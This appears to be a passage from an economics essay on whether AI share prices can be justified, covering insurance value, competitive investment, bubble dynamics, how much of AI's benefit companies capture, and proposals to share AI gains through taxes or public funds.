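The value of the payoff also depends on how rich people are when they receive it. Suppose AI pays $20 trillion only in a world where everyone is ten times richer. Under log utility (γ = 1), a dollar in that world is worth a tenth as much to its owner as a dollar today. The $20 trillion is therefore worth as much as $2 trillion today, and a 10% chance of it is worth $0.2 trillion, a fifth of the cost. Investors would need a payoff of $100 trillion to break even. If everyone became only twice as rich, they would break even with the original $20 trillion.

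This creates a difficulty for anyone who sells AI shares by promising universal wealth. The richer everyone will be, the less an investor needs the money, and the larger the payoff has to be. (How much of the wealth would reach shareholders at all is a separate problem.)

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance. If the true chance is 1%, the expected payoff is $0.2 trillion, even before any adjustment for wealth. People are bad at telling a 1% chance from a 10% one when the event has never happened, so a salesman can make a bad investment look good by choosing the higher figure.

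### AI shares as insurance

A worker whose wages AI might take away should value the same shares more than someone AI would make richer. Suppose the worker earns $60,000 and sees a 10% chance that AI will cut this to $20,000. An AI share pays $10 if that happens and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is $1. Under log utility, a dollar is worth three times as much to the worker at the lower wage, so the first such share is worth $3. The same share would be worth 10 cents to someone who would be ten times richer when it paid.

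In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models how the possibility of a sudden AI breakthrough affects the whole stock market. The breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI shares would then pay out more, so owning them would partly insure the household against the loss.

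| Yearly chance of the breakthrough | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In Chen's paper, AI shares insure investors against an event they dread, because the shares would pay if it happened. When the yearly chance of that event is 1%, investors pay twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends without being in a bubble. The possibility of human extinction reduces the premium because nobody would be left to collect the insurance. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen says that one of the later propositions is wrong as stated. The error doesn't affect the prices in the table.

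Chen's model shows that the insurance motive could be large, but not that anyone buys shares for this reason. The people who most need the insurance often can't afford much of it, since the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of shares. The shares that would pay best may belong to founders and early investors, or to companies that don't exist yet. AI shares can also fail as insurance. A programmer who bought NVIDIA in early October 2026 as protection against losing work to AI had lost almost half the money by 20 November, even though AI was no less of a threat.

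### Investing without believing the promise

Companies may spend heavily on AI mainly because they are afraid of their rivals. Take two companies that each earn $100 billion a year from existing customers. For $30 billion, either can build AI that would take $50 billion of profit from a rival without it. If both build, neither gains customers. The first company's profit is:

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
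|---|---|---|
| It builds | $70 billion | $120 billion |
| It doesn't build | $50 billion | $100 billion |

Each company does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build, and together they spend $60 billion to earn nothing extra. The railway companies of the 1840s were in much the same position. Managers who spend for this reason think customers would leave for a rival with better AI, but they don't necessarily expect AI to enlarge the economy or even their own profits.

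A company may also invest to keep a choice open. Suppose a site with a grid connection costs $10 billion now, and in two years the owner can add a data centre for $100 billion. There is a 30% chance that demand will be strong and the data centre will be worth $150 billion. Otherwise it will be worth $60 billion. A company that committed to both today would expect to lose $23 billion. But if it buys only the site and waits to see whether demand is strong, it has a 30% chance of gaining $50 billion by building. That chance is worth $15 billion on average, more than the $10 billion the site costs. Buying the site therefore makes sense even though the company will probably never build on it.

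Wang and Chen warn that estimates of fundamental value can leave out such growth options and make a fair price look like a bubble. The argument works well for land and power, but badly for chips, which lose value while the owner waits. It works worst for a contract the buyer can't cancel, because the supplier has sold the capacity and the buyer has no choice left to make.

Professional fund managers have reason to hold shares they think are too expensive, because clients usually compare a fund with an index such as the S&P 500. If NVIDIA's shares double, a manager who owns none falls well behind the index, and clients start to leave. A manager who holds the usual amount when the shares halve loses money along with everyone else and will probably keep the job. Julian Robertson, a hedge fund manager, correctly judged internet shares too expensive and refused to buy them, but clients withdrew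 billions, and he announced the closure of his funds in March 2000, the month the NASDAQ peaked.

Other investors plan to sell before the crash. They can't all get out first, but Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in 2003 how rational traders could still behave this way. In their model, a price rises past its fundamental value, and traders notice the overpricing one after another. None of them knows how many others noticed earlier. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, so a trader who sells at once gives up the gains made while the others wait. The bubble can continue even after every trader has noticed it, because no trader knows that all the others have too.

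The decision to stay depends on the odds. If a share rises by 20% in a year without a crash and falls by 40% in a year with one, while cash earns 5%, a trader who can bear the risk does better by holding the share as long as

(1 − h) × 20% − h × 40% > 5%

where h is the chance of a crash that year. This holds whenever h is below 25%. Someone who is certain that a share is overpriced, and sees a one-in-five chance of a crash within the year, should still own it. In the model, news that everyone sees at the same moment can start a crash even if it has little to do with profits, because it tells traders when the others are likely to sell.

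Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel later found that hedge funds held a lot of technology shares during the internet boom and sold many of them before prices collapsed. Not every investor gets out in time. In *Bubbles and Speculation*, an MIT lecture, Caballero recalls that Isaac Newton sold shares in the South Sea Company in April 1720 at a profit of £3,500, then bought again and lost £20,000.

### When a mistaken boom changes the economy

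Investors who overpay may also alter the economy that later determines what their shares are worth. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2025), Caballero argues that a price can be too high to last and still leave the economy permanently richer. AI does work that people used to do, so as companies install more of it, a larger part of total income goes to the owners of capital. These owners are rich and save a lot. In Caballero's model, the yearly return they require in the long run is

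R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold it. With ρ at 4%, the required return is 3% when θW is one-third and 2% when it is 1. A data centre that earns 2.5% after depreciation is then a poor investment in the first case and a good one in the second. An economy with little AI can therefore remain that way, although one with a lot of AI would sustain itself.

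Sensible investors would never move the economy from a smaller stock of capital to a larger one, because each new data centre looks unprofitable at the start. Investors who overestimate the return will build anyway. If they build enough before they discover the mistake, share prices fall but the larger stock of capital remains worth maintaining. If they discover it sooner, investment collapses and the economy returns to the smaller stock. Interest rates rise during the build-out, as companies compete for funds, and end up lower than they began. High real rates in 2026 would be consistent with this explanation, but also with several others.

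Investors pay for the transition because they buy at prices that don't last. Workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of total income. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so they can't show how much capital would be enough or how close the United States is to having it. Chips wear out so quickly that most of the capital installed during the boom would be gone if companies stopped replacing them for five years.

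## If AI brings abundance, who will earn the profits?

AI leaders usually promise workers much more than the higher wages in Caballero's model. They describe a future of abundance, in which AI makes most goods and services cheap and plentiful for nearly everyone. But shareholders are paying for decades of large expected profits, and it isn't obvious how companies can earn them by selling things for almost nothing.

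### What AI leaders have promised

Altman (2021) set out the fullest version in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March. He predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall "toward zero" and asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, goods that cost $100 today would cost about 10 cents after 20 years.

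The essay also proposes a public fund to share the wealth. Each year, the fund would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in cash. Altman assumed that American companies ($50 trillion) and land ($30 trillion) would double in value within a decade, then lose 15% because of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it would give each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year. Altman doesn't explain how companies would double in value while the prices they charge collapse.

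Musk prefers the phrase "universal high income", which he first contrasted with basic income in late 2023 (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*). In a 2025 post, he promised everyone "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else" (Axios, *AI's promise is sky-high*). In November 2025, he guessed that money would eventually "stop being relevant" (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks earlier, Tesla's shareholders had approved a pay package that could give him shares worth about $1 trillion.

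By April 2026, Musk was asking for federal cheques as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how he spoke at the White House in September about an age of abundance with better healthcare for all. *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) reports his October claim that saving money is pointless. Buying shares is a way of saving, so anyone who took this claim literally would have no reason to buy Tesla shares.

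Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about health. He suggests AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and foresees the "elimination of most cancer". He is less confident about how people would make a living afterwards, and thinks a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

Some of these promises would require a much larger economy than others. Paying roughly 270 million American adults $100,000 each would cost $27 trillion a year, nearly all of today's US GDP. If the government could collect a third of GDP for this purpose, the economy would have to be more than two and a half times its present size. Altman's $13,500 would take about an eighth of today's GDP.

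### How much of the benefit do sellers keep?

Suppose a small firm would pay up to $100 to have a contract checked. An AI company charges $5 and spends $4 running the model. The firm gains $95, which economists call consumer surplus, and the seller gains $1, so the seller captures about 1% of the $96 total benefit. If the seller had no rivals and could charge $60 for the same check, its share would be 58%.

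In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of his study. He compared productivity with profits over about fifty years, because if innovators keep much of each cost saving, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows quickly. He found that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

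The 2.2% follows almost directly from those two numbers. A benefit of $1 a year for ever is worth 1/r today, where r is the discount rate. Profits that start at a share a of the benefit and shrink at a yearly rate d are worth a/(r + d). Dividing the second by the first gives

capture = a × r / (r + d)

With a = 7%, d = 20% and r = 10%, the result is 2.3%.

Nordhaus applied this to the internet boom. He supposed that annual productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% after 1995. If its companies could keep 90% of the gains, their value should have risen by $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise in their shares by 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, it should have risen by roughly $150 billion. The shares could therefore have been far overpriced even if the technology was as good as investors believed.

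The estimate is an average for the whole non-farm business sector, including management improvements that anyone can copy. It also stops in 2001, before Google and Apple became some of the most profitable companies ever. But patents don't necessarily raise the share that companies capture by much. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena calculated in 2006 that the makers of HIV drugs had captured about 5% of the drugs' benefit.

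If an AI company's shares are worth $1 trillion more than the capital invested in it, then at a 10% discount rate the company must earn $100 billion a year in excess profit (profit beyond the normal return on that capital) forever to justify the difference. The smaller the share of AI's benefits the company keeps as excess profit, the larger those benefits must be.

| Share kept at first | Yearly shrinkage | Share kept over time | Yearly benefits needed |
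|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50% | 1.2% | $8.6 trillion |
| Nordhaus's estimate | | 2.2% | $4.5 trillion |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | $1 trillion |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | $500 billion |

If a company keeps 2.2% of the benefits it creates as profit, adding a trillion dollars to its market value requires benefits equal to about 15% of US GDP every year, compared with less than 2% if it keeps 20%. Even an investor who is sure that AI will be enormously useful still has to estimate how much of the benefit the company will keep.

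Based on its latest quarter, NVIDIA earns about $261 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of the benefit from its chips, the benefit would be nearly $12 trillion a year, which is not yet believable. NVIDIA must be keeping a far larger share than most innovators. Some of its profit also comes from its customers' investors, who are paying before the benefits arrive.

### What could raise or lower that share

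In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a fragment of a word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Prices have clearly fallen very fast, but OpenAI's list prices for those two models fell much less than that, from $30 to $5 per million tokens of input. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose prices were 100 to 200 times lower than GPT-4's.

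Falling prices don't have to hurt profits. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a task that costs it $5 and sells a billion of them, for a profit of $5 billion. If the price and the cost both fall by 90% and customers buy 20 times as many, profit doubles to $10 billion. But if a rival then forces the price down to 55 cents, profit drops to $1 billion and customers save the other $9 billion. Profit depends on the gap between price and cost, so investors can learn little from a chart of token prices alone.

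Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit that gap. Suppose the best closed model is worth $100 to a customer, while an open one is worth $90 and costs $2 to run. The open model leaves the customer $88 better off, so the lab can charge at most $12 for its closed one. If running the closed model costs $4, the lab keeps $8 of a $96 benefit. The lab can charge only for its lead over the open model, and it has to pay for research to keep that lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model.

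A small lead in accuracy can be worth a lot on long tasks. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets 98% right. Customers who use AI for long programming tasks may therefore pay many times more for a slightly better model, while customers who want emails summarised will take the cheapest one that works.

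Switching costs help sellers too, though probably less than they hope. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on one lab's models and would have to spend $1 million to move its software and staff to another. At a 10% annual interest rate, avoiding that cost is worth $100,000 a year, so the lab can charge about 5% more than its rival. AI agents may also make switching cheaper, since they are good at rewriting software.

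Scarce compute keeps prices up, but the extra money goes to whoever owns the compute, such as the companies that rent it to Anthropic short-term. If several labs have equally good models and too few chips, the chip makers and the owners of power and land will earn more than the labs. These extra earnings also last only until supply catches up.

A lab that automated its own research could gain a much larger share, because its lead would grow even if rivals fell no further behind in time. METR found that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If automated research halved the doubling time, a rival six months behind could handle tasks only a tenth as long.

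This is the best argument for very high valuations, but it has gaps. Rivals would automate their research too, and they can train their models on the leader's output. Customers may not need AI that can do ever longer tasks. And a lab that took full advantage of its lead would charge just below the price of the next-best option. If a person does a job for $100 and no other AI can do it, the lab can charge $90 even if its own cost is a few cents. Investors would then get their profits without customers getting abundance, because customers would save only 10%.

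### Who buys if wages fall?

Hanna and Bender report that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" and produce a "consumer cornucopia" in which making one more item costs almost nothing. One worry is that people without wages can't buy much, even at low prices.

A small research firm turned this worry into a story that helped to push share prices down in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, American shares fall 38% from their peak, and labour's share of GDP drops from 56% to 46%. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About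 AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

Most economists who replied were unimpressed. Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) points out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of somebody's income. If labour's share falls by ten points, the owners of capital receive the difference and spend or invest it. Albrecht is right that "Ghost GDP" can't exist, but the identity also holds in a slump, so it doesn't rule one out.

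Suppose workers spend 95% of their income and owners spend 40%, and leave out government and trade. Output starts at 100.

| | Before | Labour's share falls, investment rises | Labour's share falls, investment doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 56 | 46 | 39 |
| Owners' income | 44 | 54 | 45 |
| Consumption | 71 | 65 | 55 |
| Investment | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 84 |

Income equals output in every column. In the middle column, owners invest everything they don't spend, and total output holds up although workers are poorer. In the last column, owners try to save more than companies want to invest, so sales fall until saving and investment match. The owners end up with hardly more than they had at the start, so a slump of this kind would be bad for AI investors too.

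In *On that AI “doom loop”*, Shearing (2026) considers this a plausible risk if a few technology companies earn most of the gains and save them. At present, the largest ones are investing their gains and even borrowing to invest more. The risk would come later, if investment slowed while the profits continued, which is also when shareholders expect their money back.

Falling prices should help sustain demand. Citadel Securities argues that cheaper production raises what people's incomes can buy, and so what they consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Tyler Cowen goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), arguing that AI's owners can't earn billions from a large supply of new goods unless most people can afford a lot of them. That is likely but not certain, because companies and rich households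 can buy a great deal from each other. By Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners already account for more than half of American consumer spending.

Citrini's story also works only if competition is fierce everywhere except among the sellers of AI. In it, AI starts price wars in software, insurance and food delivery, yet the owners of AI grow very rich. Josh Barro's newsletter Very Serious notes that when competition destroys a delivery company's fees, the savings go to diners, drivers and restaurants, which is hard to reconcile with gains that go mostly to AI firms.

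*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines why companies would keep cutting staff even if they could all see that it was ruining their customers. In its illustrative example, AI does a $100 task for $30, which saves the company $70, but the laid-off worker spends $35 less on the industry's products. If ten companies share the market, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each company therefore automates almost twice as much as would be best for all ten together, which leaves both their owners and their workers worse off.

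The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products and that wages never change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and still find too much automation. But the $35 is a loss to one industry, and some of that money will reach other industries. Whether the whole economy loses depends on the balance between saving and investment, as in Shearing's case.

Albrecht uses comparative advantage to argue that people would still have work. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients, it can do either 100 human hours' worth of coding or 10 of care in an hour. Using AI for care therefore gives up 10 hours' worth of coding for each hour of human care it replaces, while a person providing that care gives up only one, so people should do the caring. This shows that people would have something useful to do, but not that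 it would pay well. If compute became so plentiful that an AI could provide an hour of care for $1, few patients would pay a person much more for the same thing.

So far the job losses are small. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was cutting about 16,000 American jobs a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). At that rate, unemployment would take about 50 years to rise from a little over 4% to Citrini's 10.2%. But the total may hide more serious harm to some groups. Fortune (2026) reported in July that this harm appears only when economists separate workers by age and by how much of their work AI can do.

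A long stagnation in wages seems more likely than Citrini's crash. In Britain in the early 1800s, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause", output per person grew while wages hardly moved. Factory owners did well for decades without sharing much of the gain, because they and their investors kept buying machines. AI companies could also be very profitable while wages stagnate, but few people would call that abundance.

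### How people could share the gains, and what it would cost investors

A tax on excess profit is the simplest method. If the government took half of that profit, the company with the extra trillion of value would have to earn $200 billion a year before tax instead of $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Alap Shah, who co-wrote the Citrini scenario, wants governments to tax windfall gains from AI. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed shifting taxes from wages towards company profits and capital gains, with possible levies on automated labour. It didn't suggest a corporate tax rate, so investors can't work out what the plan would cost them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

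A single AI company would not earn back what it paid in such taxes, although some people argue that the taxes would pay for themselves by giving AI companies more customers. If households spend 5% of the money on the company's products and it keeps half of that as profit, it gets back 2.5 cents for each dollar of tax.

The fund Altman proposed in 2021 would take shares instead of cash, and it would cost shareholders more than he assumed. At an 8% discount rate and 4% growth, a share is worth 25 times next year's payout. Losing 2.5% of the stake every year would cut that to about 15 times, a loss of 39% rather than his 15%. With 6% growth the loss would be 57%, so the tax would fall hardest on the companies with the most distant profits. Altman suggested phasing it in as the economy grew, which would reduce the loss.

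OpenAI's April paper also proposes a public wealth fund, with AI companies providing some of the starting money. A fund that buys shares at the market price costs other investors nothing, but taxpayers risk overpaying. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed paying people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, according to Fortune. If all 340 million Americans received it, the payments would exceed NVIDIA's current profit.

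OpenAI once had an unusual limit on what its investors could earn. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Even a cap this high matters a great deal to an investor betting on an extreme result. Suppose an investor has a 1% chance of earning 1,000 times the investment and a 20% chance of earning five times, and otherwise loses everything. The average payoff is 11 times the investment without the cap and twice the investment with it.

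In its terms, OpenAI also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", but they still put in billions. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring, so in this case the need for money did change a promise to share the wealth. The non-profit now benefits from modest as well as extreme success, but it gave up its claim to nearly everything above the caps.

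Pledges by founders are cheaper for other shareholders. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Those gifts cost the other shareholders nothing, although Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations does cost them. But donors choose who benefits, and a pension system can't rely on what they intend to give.

None of these methods guarantees that a larger income will buy more. Musk says that AI will produce so many goods that federal cheques won't cause inflation. Karl Widerquist, a scholar of basic income, calls this possible but wishful in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. If AI makes software cheap but housing stays scarce, a cheque for everyone will mostly raise rents.

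### Which promises fit together

Cheap AI and large profits can exist together, but only in some circumstances.

| Circumstances | What customers get | Who earns lasting profits |
|---|---|---|
| Several equally good labs, plenty of compute | AI at close to its cost | Few sellers of AI |
| Several equally good labs, scarce compute | Dearer AI, until supply catches up | Owners of chips, power and land |
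| One lab far ahead, which charges all it can | A small saving on what they pay now | That lab |
| One lab somewhat ahead of cheap rivals | Most of a very large benefit | That lab, while its lead lasts |
| Cheap AI and low wages, with no sharing | Low prices, but many people with little to spend | Owners, if they keep investing |
| Cheap AI with heavy taxes or public ownership | Low prices and money to spend | Investors, after the public's share |

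AI leaders need the fourth case to keep their promises to both customers and shareholders. It requires enormous benefits, because sellers keep only a small share of them. Suppose investors value all AI companies together at $10 trillion more than the capital invested in them. If the companies kept Nordhaus's 2.2% of the benefits, AI would have to provide $45 trillion of benefits a year, about one and a half times US GDP. If they kept 5%, as the makers of HIV drugs did, it would have to provide $20 trillion a year. Neither is impossible if AI transforms the economy, though a dollar of profit would then be worth less to investors who were already rich.

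Altman's 2021 essay depends on an even stronger assumption about demand. If prices halve every two years, they fall to 1/32 of their starting level in a decade. For companies to double in value in that time with the same profit margins, they would have to sell about 64 times as much. People might well use 64 times as much computing, but they won't use 64 times as much food or housing.
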